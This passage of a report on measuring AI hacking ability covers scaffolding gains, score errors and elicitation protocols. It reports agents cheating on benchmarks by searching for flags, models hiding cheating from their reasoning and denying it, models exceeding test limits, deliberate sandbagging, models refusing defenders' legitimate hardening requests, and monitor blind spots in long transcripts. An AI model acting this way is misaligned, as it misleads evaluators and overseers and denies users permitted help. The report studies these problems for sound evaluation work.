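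Changing how agents work together, without improving the model, can have an effect as large as the one in Firefox. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. Agents that coordinated and shared information found 266, nearly 13 times as many, using about 27 million tokens, or about four times as many.

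### Small models on the same flaws

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Aisle tried to show that much weaker models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave eight inexpensive models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight identified the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, a tiny fraction of the number leading models are usually thought to have. One small model also worked out the much subtler OpenBSD flaw, but most of the others failed.

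The obvious objection is that Fort supplied the relevant code and some context about what it did, while Mythos Preview had to find the right place among thousands of files. Fort acknowledges not having tested discovery from start to finish.

A second problem was that a model could have scored eight out of eight by calling every function vulnerable. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but cleared the repaired version in only six. One model cleared it every time, and three never did.

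False alarms matter much more when the model has to search a whole system. Suppose 35 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner flags 90% of the flawed files and 10% of the sound ones. It would score 90% on a test that contained only flawed code, but on the whole system it would flag about 32 flawed files and nearly 3,500 sound ones, so a reviewer would have to read more than 100 reports for each real flaw.

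Fort answered the first objection by building a basic scanner that runs the same checks on every file in a system. Six models searched the complete 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. In *System Over Model*, Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of reports remained after automatic filtering. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100.

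This is much better evidence of latent ability, because nobody had pointed the model at the new bugs. The scanner is still far from matching Mythos Preview. When Fort tested it on 15 flaws that Aisle had found in OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful. Fort also wrote the scanner after Anthropic had shown what kinds of flaws to look for, and his company sells a rival service.

An independent attempt to repeat the FreeBSD result shows that one run can be misleading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Aisle's scanner on about 50 files with two small open models, and neither run reported the known flaw, mostly because of bad luck. When run again on the vulnerable file, one model identified the flaw all 17 times. The other had recognised the flaw but failed to confirm it, and on repeated checks it confirmed the flaw in 11 of 14 tries.

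False alarms were harder to remove. The first model's original run produced 30 supposedly valid findings, and only one was a real defect, though not the one clearbluejar was looking for. An extra stage that made the same model check each finding more carefully cut the list to five. It also kept the known flaw when clearbluejar added it. Some of a small model's apparent poor judgement is therefore a fault of the scaffold, although a person still had to check the remaining five findings.

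Niels Provos, a security researcher, avoided hindsight by looking for new flaws. In a 2026 article published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes using a new scaffold with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The scaffolded models found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used projects that had been fuzzed for years. GLM 5.1 found one that had been in the code for 18 years. A typical investigation cost $30 to $150.

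Provos also tried the models on the OpenBSD flaw, which was in code he had added in 1998. Sonnet 4.6 identified it, and Opus 4.6 confirmed it with some manual steering. This is weaker evidence than the new discoveries because he knew what the models were supposed to find. He also had to help with parts of the work on new flaws, and a smaller model could not run the scaffold at all. Better scaffolding clearly got more out of models less capable than Mythos Preview, but only those already good enough to use it.

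### What AI had found before April 2026

Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in well-tested software before Mythos Preview did. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had uncovered more than 500 previously unknown flaws across open-source projects by early March. This was within weeks of its release, so its ability could not have gone unnoticed for long.

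In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent that grew out of Project Naptime, had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database. The researchers had narrowed the search by directing it to recent changes in the code. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 18 real flaws besides those the organisers had planted. Those systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, so the finds can't be credited entirely to the models. Both projects show that AI systems could find real flaws well before Mythos Preview, but on a far smaller scale.

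There is also evidence that models improved during this period. On the hardest private tasks in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolding, but its tests do not separate their effects.

Cheaper models made similar progress in 2026. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told Johnson that these models can now sometimes overtake an expensive one if users give them more time. Six months earlier, he said, an open model on a long and complicated task "would just get lost". This is good evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities are not unique, but it does little to show that they were latent in older models. If more time did not help the earlier generation, a lack of time was probably not the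 only reason it failed.

Results from curl, a data-transfer program on billions of devices, support the sceptics. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The first scan with Mythos Preview, in May, listed five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, which was of low severity. He saw no evidence that the model was significantly better than the earlier tools.

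Improvement was unusually hard to demonstrate on curl because the earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws. A model that could find everything its predecessors found and a little more would have had only the additional flaws to report. Conversely, finding many flaws in neglected code does not prove that a model is much better than its predecessors, since they might have found many of the same flaws there.

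Mythos Preview had not found every flaw in curl either. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that it could find no more and that OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing to report. Within days, Fort had submitted 29 reports from Aisle's full system, and curl's security team accepted six as new vulnerabilities, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). As with fuzzers, one tool still found flaws after another had stopped finding them. Fort does not name the models his system used, so the result shows the value of a different setup but not necessarily the latent ability of an older model.

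### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different conclusions about these two skills. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

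Epoch took its scores from several developers and testers, so differences in scaffolds or budgets could account for part of the lead. But the rise in exploitation was large even where Anthropic repeated its own test. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn Firefox flaws the model had found into working attacks, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29 attempts.

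Epoch found that no public benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so it looked at the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had published. Their number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The surge coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic, so Epoch considers it unclear how much of a practical advantage the model has at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It sees stronger evidence that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

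Epoch also points out that people were comparing different versions of the model. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. Mozilla says it found the 271 Firefox flaws with "an early version". If this was the weaker one, the Firefox result owes less to an exceptional model than the headlines suggested.

The share of capability that is latent is probably larger for discovering flaws than for exploiting them, because discovery benefits more from simple repetition. Thousands of agents can each examine a different file, a single correct insight may be enough to find a flaw, and a memory-error detector can confirm many of the results automatically. A model that notices a flaw only once in ten attempts is still very useful in such a search, but most of what it could find stays hidden until someone pays for the attempts.

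An exploit usually requires many steps that all have to work. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing m steps is

P = qᵐ

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 1.2% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%, or 31 times as often. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore let a model that almost always failed succeed often, even if it has learned no new technique. Real agents can go back and correct mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration.

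This also means that a model with a low success rate still has some ability. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the Opus 4.6 experiment, or roughly $2,000 per working exploit, which some attackers would gladly pay. However, the two successes may have come from unusually easy flaws, in which case more attempts on the others might have achieved nothing. Anthropic does not report how Opus 4.6 would have done with a scaffold designed for this work, so its latent ability could have been greater than two successes suggest, though a better scaffold alone seems very unlikely to have produced 181.

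### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would fill in all four cells of the Firefox table. It would run Opus 4.6, or preferably several older models, in both the old and new setups, and do the same with Mythos Preview. The share of the increase that was latent in the older model would then be

latent share = [N(old model, new setup) − N(old model, old setup)] / [N(new model, new setup) − N(old model, old setup)]

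where N is the number of confirmed flaws. Suppose Opus 4.6 would have found 50 flaws in Mozilla's pipeline with the same budget as Mythos Preview. The latent share would be (50 − 22) / (271 − 22), or about 11%. If it would have found 200, the share would be about 71%. Nothing that Mozilla has published rules out either figure. If the new setup included powerful conventional tools, the researchers would also need to measure what those tools found on their own, and subtract it.

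Equal budgets could mean equal tokens or equal money, and the choice matters because cheaper models can make many more attempts for the same price. The experiment should report results for both. It should also record when each model found each flaw, to show whether an older model was still finding more when its budget ran out.

The code must be new to every model. A model trained after April 2026 may have read about the flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and any program that an AI tool has already searched will have lost the flaws that are easier to find. Recently written code would avoid the first problem but contain no decades-old mistakes. A company's private code would suit the experiment better if nobody had scanned it before. Every model should search an identical copy, without hints or human steering, and the people who check the reports should not know which model wrote them.

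Exploitation needs a separate test, because a model that finds more flaws also has more to exploit. Researchers should give every model the same confirmed flaws, leave the usual protections on, and allow enough attempts to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero. Mozilla says it can easily swap one model for another in its pipeline, so the largest obstacle to testing discovery may be finding enough people to check the reported flaws.

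## Errors that inflate or hide measured ability

An automatic check confirms that an agent submitted the right flag, but not whether the agent solved the puzzle or copied the flag from a web page. It also can't show why an agent failed. An elicitation gap is the difference between two scores, so an error in either score can make the gap look too large or too small.

### Agents that look up the answer

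In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents cheat on Cybench. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 transcripts, the full records of what each agent wrote and did. The agents could search the web, where competitors have posted solutions to many Cybench tasks. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent searched for the solution to its particular task or looked for the flag in the test's own files.

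| Instruction to the models | Tasks passed | Solved without cheating | Share of passes involving cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two of them without cheating, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a fivefold inflation of its score.

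The 15-point figure probably exaggerates the error, because a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to solve the tasks legitimately, it solved nine cleanly. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 cleanly, up from eight and one more than its original total with cheating included. Each model had only one run per task, and differences of up to four tasks could be chance, but the averages show the same pattern. If the audit caught nearly all the cheating, the models' real success rate was about 35%, so the 41.5% they scored without that instruction was about six or seven points too high.

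The error was much larger on some tasks. Without an instruction, the models passed three cryptography puzzles 20 times, cheating every time. Across all runs with the other two instructions, they solved those puzzles without cheating only once. An evaluator who trusted the raw scores would have credited several models with skills they almost never showed.

### Why earlier audits found much less

CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched its Cybench logs in late 2025 and confirmed only four runs in which an agent had used a published solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues put this at about 0.3% of the logs. They also cite an audit from April 2026 in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, involved cheating.

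CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the 3.4% and 37.1% are shares of passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's cheated passes come to 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Kouremetis and colleagues also report that models tried to cheat on 33% of tasks, a figure that is higher because it includes failed attempts. Failed attempts can't explain the 37.1%, because it covers only passes.

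Part of the difference comes from Dreadnode's broader definition, which counted a search that named the puzzle even if it returned nothing useful, whereas the April audit required a confirmed download. Dreadnode's agents also had dedicated search tools, and most of the models in CAISI's logs were older. The lack of an instruction probably mattered a lot too, since the strictest warning reduced the share of cheated passes to 5.9%, not far from 3.4%. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

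Results from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* support the idea that the setup affects how often models cheat. AISI's hacking tasks come with rules, and all five models it tested tried to break them. They did so at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For the three models that were also in Dreadnode's study, AISI's rate falls between Dreadnode's rate with the strictest warning and its rate with no instruction. GPT-5.4, for example, tried to cheat on 8.7% of Dreadnode's tasks with the warning and 56.5% with no instruction.

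### How much of a scaffold's gain survives

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model's estimated 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheated runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, assumes that the model could not have succeeded without cheating, so it may understate a dangerous ability.

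The same choice affects measurements of what a scaffold adds. If a model passes s₁ tasks in a basic scaffold and s₂ in a better one, and the shares of those passes that involved cheating are c₁ and c₂, the gain in clean solves is

clean gain = s₂(1 − c₂) − s₁(1 − c₁)

Take the comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which one model solved seven of 33 Cybench tasks in the weakest scaffold and 15 in Claude Code. Nothing suggests that the agents in that study cheated. But suppose that 5.9% of the passes in the weakest scaffold had involved cheating and 37.1% of those in Claude Code, the lowest and highest shares in Dreadnode's audit:

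| Treatment of cheated passes | Weakest scaffold | Claude Code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as successes | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| None count | 6.6 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| 54% count | 6.8 | 12.4 | 5.6 |

The last row allows for tasks that models cheated on but could have solved honestly. In Dreadnode's study, clean solves rose from 132 without an instruction to 174 under the strictest warning. That increase of 42, divided by the 78 passes that had involved cheating, gives a rough estimate that models could have earned 54% of those passes honestly. On these assumptions, between 36% and 70% of the reported gain remains. If the shares were reversed, with more cheating in the weakest scaffold, the gain in clean solves would be 9.7 tasks, more than the eight reported.

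Agents could well cheat more in some scaffolds than in others, because a browser and a higher step limit give them more opportunity. In one of Dreadnode's runs, an agent worked honestly for more than 200 messages before it searched for the solution. With a lower step limit, the same run might have counted as an honest failure.

### Memorised answers and tuned scaffolds

CAISI and *CTFusion* (2026) both distinguish looking up an answer during the test from having learned it in training. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers but not from recalling memorised ones. Memorisation is also harder to detect, because the agent need not do anything suspicious. Palisade's agent, for instance, correctly stated nine flags when told not to solve the puzzles.

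Agents can also inflate their scores by recalling fixes for real flaws, which developers usually publish. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes strong early results on a security benchmark, especially for Claude Opus 4.8. A closer review found that agents had inflated some scores by recalling the published fixes or finding information left in their workspace. Compagna's company runs the benchmark, so it had little reason to invent the problem. No study reliably measures how much memorisation adds to scores on hacking tasks, because researchers rarely have a version of a model that never saw the answers.

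A researcher can also overfit a scaffold to a benchmark by trying many versions and reporting the best. Part of the apparent improvement is then luck, and Dreadnode's data allow a rough estimate of its size. Where no cheating occurred, a task's result changed between two instructions 18.9% of the time. If that reflects ordinary variation between runs, the number of tasks solved out of 23 has a standard deviation of

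√(23 × 0.189 / 2) ≈ 1.5 tasks

The best of ten results drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who tried ten equally good scaffolds once each on those 23 tasks should therefore expect the best score to be about 2.3 tasks above average, a gain of ten percentage points from chance alone. Running the winning scaffold again would remove this error, but not any gain from advice written for those particular tasks, such as the rules that the ClawsBench researchers drew up after studying earlier failures. Finding out whether such advice helps elsewhere requires testing it on new tasks.

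### Refusals and faulty tests

Safeguards can make a new model score like an older one. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 classifiers that detect hacking requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, and an outsider who ran those tests on the public version would have measured mostly Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which doesn't have those safeguards, scores much higher on skills such as exploit development.

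*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators dealt with this. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on general tasks, found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in its index. Artificial Analysis left those answers in the score. The score is therefore a fair measure of what customers get, but the wrong measure of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

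Models can refuse much more often in security work, even when defenders ask for help. Scale Labs analysed conversations in which defenders sought help from models and found that 12.2% ended in outright refusal. Models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and no requests for log analysis. If a model could complete 80% of a test's tasks but refused them at the 43.8% rate, it would score only about 45%.

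Evaluators can avoid this error by testing a version with fewer safeguards, but that has its own risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models acted beyond the test's intended limits. OpenAI blamed how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared two ways of detecting them, a keyword list and a language model judge. The keyword list would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. Gringras measured safety rather than hacking skill, but an evaluator who reran only the attempts that a keyword list flagged as refusals could make the same mistake.

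Some failures come from the test itself. Dreadnode's researchers threw out one set of results because Grok 4.20 stopped within six messages on 18 of the 23 tasks, often without using a tool. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded the model was weak. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and tool faults in a review of 6,390 test transcripts.

In their audit of TerminalBench, Buchanan and colleagues found that the grader didn't match the instructions in 57% of the 28 tasks they repaired. One grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, a rule missing from the instructions. A change outside the benchmark, such as to a software package, had broken 43% of the repaired tasks. Some tasks had more than one fault.

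Repairing the broken tasks helped strong agents most, because most of those tasks were hard. Across 19 agents, the trend implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that had scored 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained at least seven points more than the trend predicted, while the two weakest agents' scores fell. Time limits also hid ability, and for some scaffolds about 68% of failures were timeouts. Faulty tests may therefore understate the ability of the models that evaluators worry about most.

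### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is the hardest downward error to study because researchers have no confirmed natural cases. They rely instead on artificial ones, such as Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit-breaking, a stronger training method, to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

Better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Most hacking tests are more like the programming problems, since the agent has to produce a working answer. A prompt that reveals hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that it would reveal hidden hacking skill.

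Later work made sandbagging look harder to detect, but made ability look somewhat easier to measure despite it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train two models to sandbag and three honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, but correctly classified only one of the five models as sandbagging or honest. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

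Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score was not proof that a model had been sandbagging. This doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do.

However, training on the demonstration worked only when it came from the same kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing also failed, although it had succeeded in *The Elicitation Game*. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons.

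For METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts, researchers searched existing runs for sandbagging and found none, but in 32 runs an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. Giving up early lowers a score whether or not the model intended it to.

### What transcript checks catch and miss

Nobody can read every transcript closely, so evaluators use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewer a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark. The list probably helps less with methods nobody has thought of. AISI combines an automatic monitor with manual review and says, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. It treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

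Cheating is especially easy to miss in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewer overlooked it in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the reviewer reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and gave unresolved cases to a person. They did not test the first reviewer independently before the study.

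In METR's tests, the best monitors caught 80–90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, roughly the rate AISI found. A monitor this accurate would catch 80 to 90 of them, miss 10 to 20 and wrongly flag 45 honest runs, which a person could check. If only 10 runs involved sandbagging, it would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag about 50 others. Even this may be optimistic, because METR had to instruct a model to sandbag to get its examples, and many of them were obvious.

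Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and said that cheating was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of it either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

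Some rules check only for errors that inflate scores. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every passing run and gives no credit for solutions found online. It does not require records of failed runs, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model failed because of a refusal or a broken tool. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants chances to cheat, acknowledges that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the chances provided.

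Instructions help but do not replace secure tests. With the strictest warning, the number of tasks on which Dreadnode's agents searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which they looked in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Turning off the internet would stop the searches, but it would also remove a tool that attackers have. *CTFusion* points out that looking up techniques is a normal part of solving these puzzles. Using unpublished tasks and leaving the internet on avoids both problems until someone posts the solutions.

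## How evaluators try to put an upper limit on what was missed

Correcting for cheating, refusals and faulty tests makes a score accurate for the setup that produced it. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much better an attacker could do with a different setup. Evaluators can estimate this in several ways, but each requires some assumption about attackers, future methods or untested tasks in addition to test scores.

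### Limits on attackers and limits on the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model through prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding. This estimate would be too low if a criminal had a better scaffold than the evaluator's. "Generalisation-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that the model itself might do on real inputs, which could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing. A model that recognised tests and held back in them would make this estimate too low.

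In both cases the evaluator uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The stand-in for attackers is a group of testers called a red team. A comparison of the red team's labour and skill with the attackers' can stay valid as published methods improve, because the red team can read the same papers as a lone criminal.

But a red team can't substitute for the entire research community, so Redwood Research suggests treating the deployment as fixed for a limited period and rerunning the tests as methods improve. This works only if the developer keeps the model's weights secure, because otherwise the developer can't do much about a worrying result.

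Comparing labour doesn't help when a model holds back, so evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" version, which developers have trained to comply with any request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Fine-tuning tends to remove habits that show up during training, such as a general reluctance to do harm, but it could miss narrower ones. Suppose an evaluator trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks, chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, where the training may not affect it.

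Evaluators can also underestimate a model's capability if they train it on human demonstrations. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might therefore do worse than one that used its own strategy.

### METR's guidelines

METR tries to estimate which capabilities a moderate amount of elicitation would reveal, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work. Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands on a command line, see their results and manage tasks that exceed its memory. If several versions of the agent exist, evaluators use the strongest.

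Even these minimum requirements would have ruled out the format of Meta's buffer-overflow test, published a month later. GPT-4 Turbo scored far lower on that test than it later did with Project Naptime's scaffold.

The evaluator then works through failures on a set of practice tasks. They can stop when no "spurious" failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They can also stop if fixing the five most important causes of failure only leads to new ones.

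Suppose an agent then passes eight of 20 test tasks. It refuses three, a broken tool ruins two, and it fails the other seven for no obvious reason. The raw score is 40%. METR lets the evaluator count the refusals and tool failures as successes, which raises the score to 65%. This may overestimate the agent's ability, since it might have failed some of those five tasks anyway, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate when the aim is an upper limit.

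The seven unexplained failures still count as failures, although a better scaffold might turn some of them into successes. A safety margin has to cover that possibility, but the guidelines give no formula for its size. Evaluators declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

This declaration covers only known methods. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large improvement within a week, and does not ask evaluators to rule this out. An honest evaluator could therefore sign the declaration and still miss an improvement like the one Palisade achieved on InterCode-CTF after several weeks of work.

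METR recommends checking the declaration afterwards, by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. Some problems are visible sooner:

- An agent that fails even easy tasks probably needs better elicitation.
- A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests that the evaluator has fitted the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks.
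- A score that drops after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs may mean that someone is gaming the test.

Evaluators can also apply the whole procedure to a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they already know. If the procedure works, locking the model should not change its score. METR designed the guidelines for tests of autonomous AI but suggests that they could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities (METR, 2024).

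### AISI's protocol and its choice of attacker

AISI introduced its own protocol, a checklist for elicitation experiments, in July 2025. Testers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for obvious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try the known prompting techniques. They also report what did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

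The checklist makes experiments easier to compare and obvious omissions less likely, but it cannot show how much a technique nobody thought of would have added. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and expects its advice on the more intuitive parts to change.

NAAIMES adopts one of AISI's safeguards, dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their setup on roughly 70–80% and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The guide describes tuning on the tasks used for the final score as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It mainly covers simpler tests than those for agents, but says many of its practices carry over.

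NAAIMES also notes that evaluators are not always looking for an upper limit when they elicit capabilities. They may only want to know how a model performs in typical use, and would then report an average. For risk assessment, NAAIMES suggests worst-case statistics.

AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and computing power, so an evaluator can report separate scores for different kinds of attacker. The evaluator might test a model in a standard scaffold with 10 million tokens to represent an amateur, then with expert advice, a custom scaffold and 100 million tokens to represent a well-funded group. If the scores are close, the model's danger depends little on who is using it. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that the low end of a budget curve is informative about attackers with few resources and the high end about those with many.

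### Minimum informative budgets

The number of tokens needed depends on the model and the tasks. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it aims to define by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. If a larger budget doesn't let the model solve any new tasks, a low score is less likely to result from stopping too early.

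On AISI's hacking tasks, even 50 million tokens may be too few, since all ten models' scores were still rising at that point. Any minimum token budget also needs updating as newer models benefit from larger budgets.

The upper limit also depends on how evaluators define "within reach". McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two of five runs, which excludes lucky successes. This makes sense for comparing models but is less cautious as a limit on misuse. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet the standard in about 8% of such tests, but an attacker with 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

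A curve can also level off for more than one reason. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off within the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps on average. In other tests, a cap on turns or a scaffold that manages memory badly may flatten the curve. A minimum informative budget can therefore show that tokens are no longer the main obstacle in one setup, but another setup might still do better.

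Large budgets are expensive, so AISI is also trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. It lists this as an open question.

### Margins measured in training compute

A safety margin needs a unit. Ten percentage points on a hacking test may represent a very different amount of ability from ten points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring improvements by the extra training compute that would have the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C uses some technique, such as a scaffold, and gets a score that would otherwise take compute C′. Then

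compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. These figures match the five- to twentyfold range that AISI cites, but 20 is not a maximum. The same technique could also help far more on one benchmark than on another:

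| Technique | Large gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language benchmarks |
| Training on cleaned technical text, then taking the most common of many answers | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | Over 6 on two science and technology benchmarks |
| Training on cleaned technical text alone | Over 67 on mathematics benchmarks | About 5 on science and technology benchmarks |
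| Giving the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark | Lower on others |

A developer could use such figures to set what Davidson and colleagues call a "safety buffer", by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If the developer expected models to become dangerous at a certain amount of training compute, a tenfold buffer would mean introducing protections at one-tenth of that amount.

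The average gain is a poor guide to how large this margin should be. Suppose a technique gives a fivefold gain on nine kinds of task and a 2,000-fold gain on a tenth. The geometric mean, which suits multipliers, is

5^0.9 × 2,000^0.1 ≈ 9

A tenfold margin would cover this average but be 200 times too small for the tenth kind of task. Attackers can choose the tasks where a technique helps them most, so the largest gain matters more to a safety decision than the average.

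Attackers can also combine techniques, but Davidson and colleagues could not say how much a combination would add in total. Two tenfold gains would make a hundredfold gain if they multiplied. Cost is also a low barrier. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimates that GPT-4's training compute cost $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

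The survey is weak evidence about hacking because the benchmarks behind its estimates measured other skills. Davidson and colleagues also relied on results from other researchers' papers, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They lacked the data to calculate a gain for two of the scaffolds they examined. The method is especially difficult to apply where models score zero without the technique, since nobody can say how much extra training would have been needed to raise the score.

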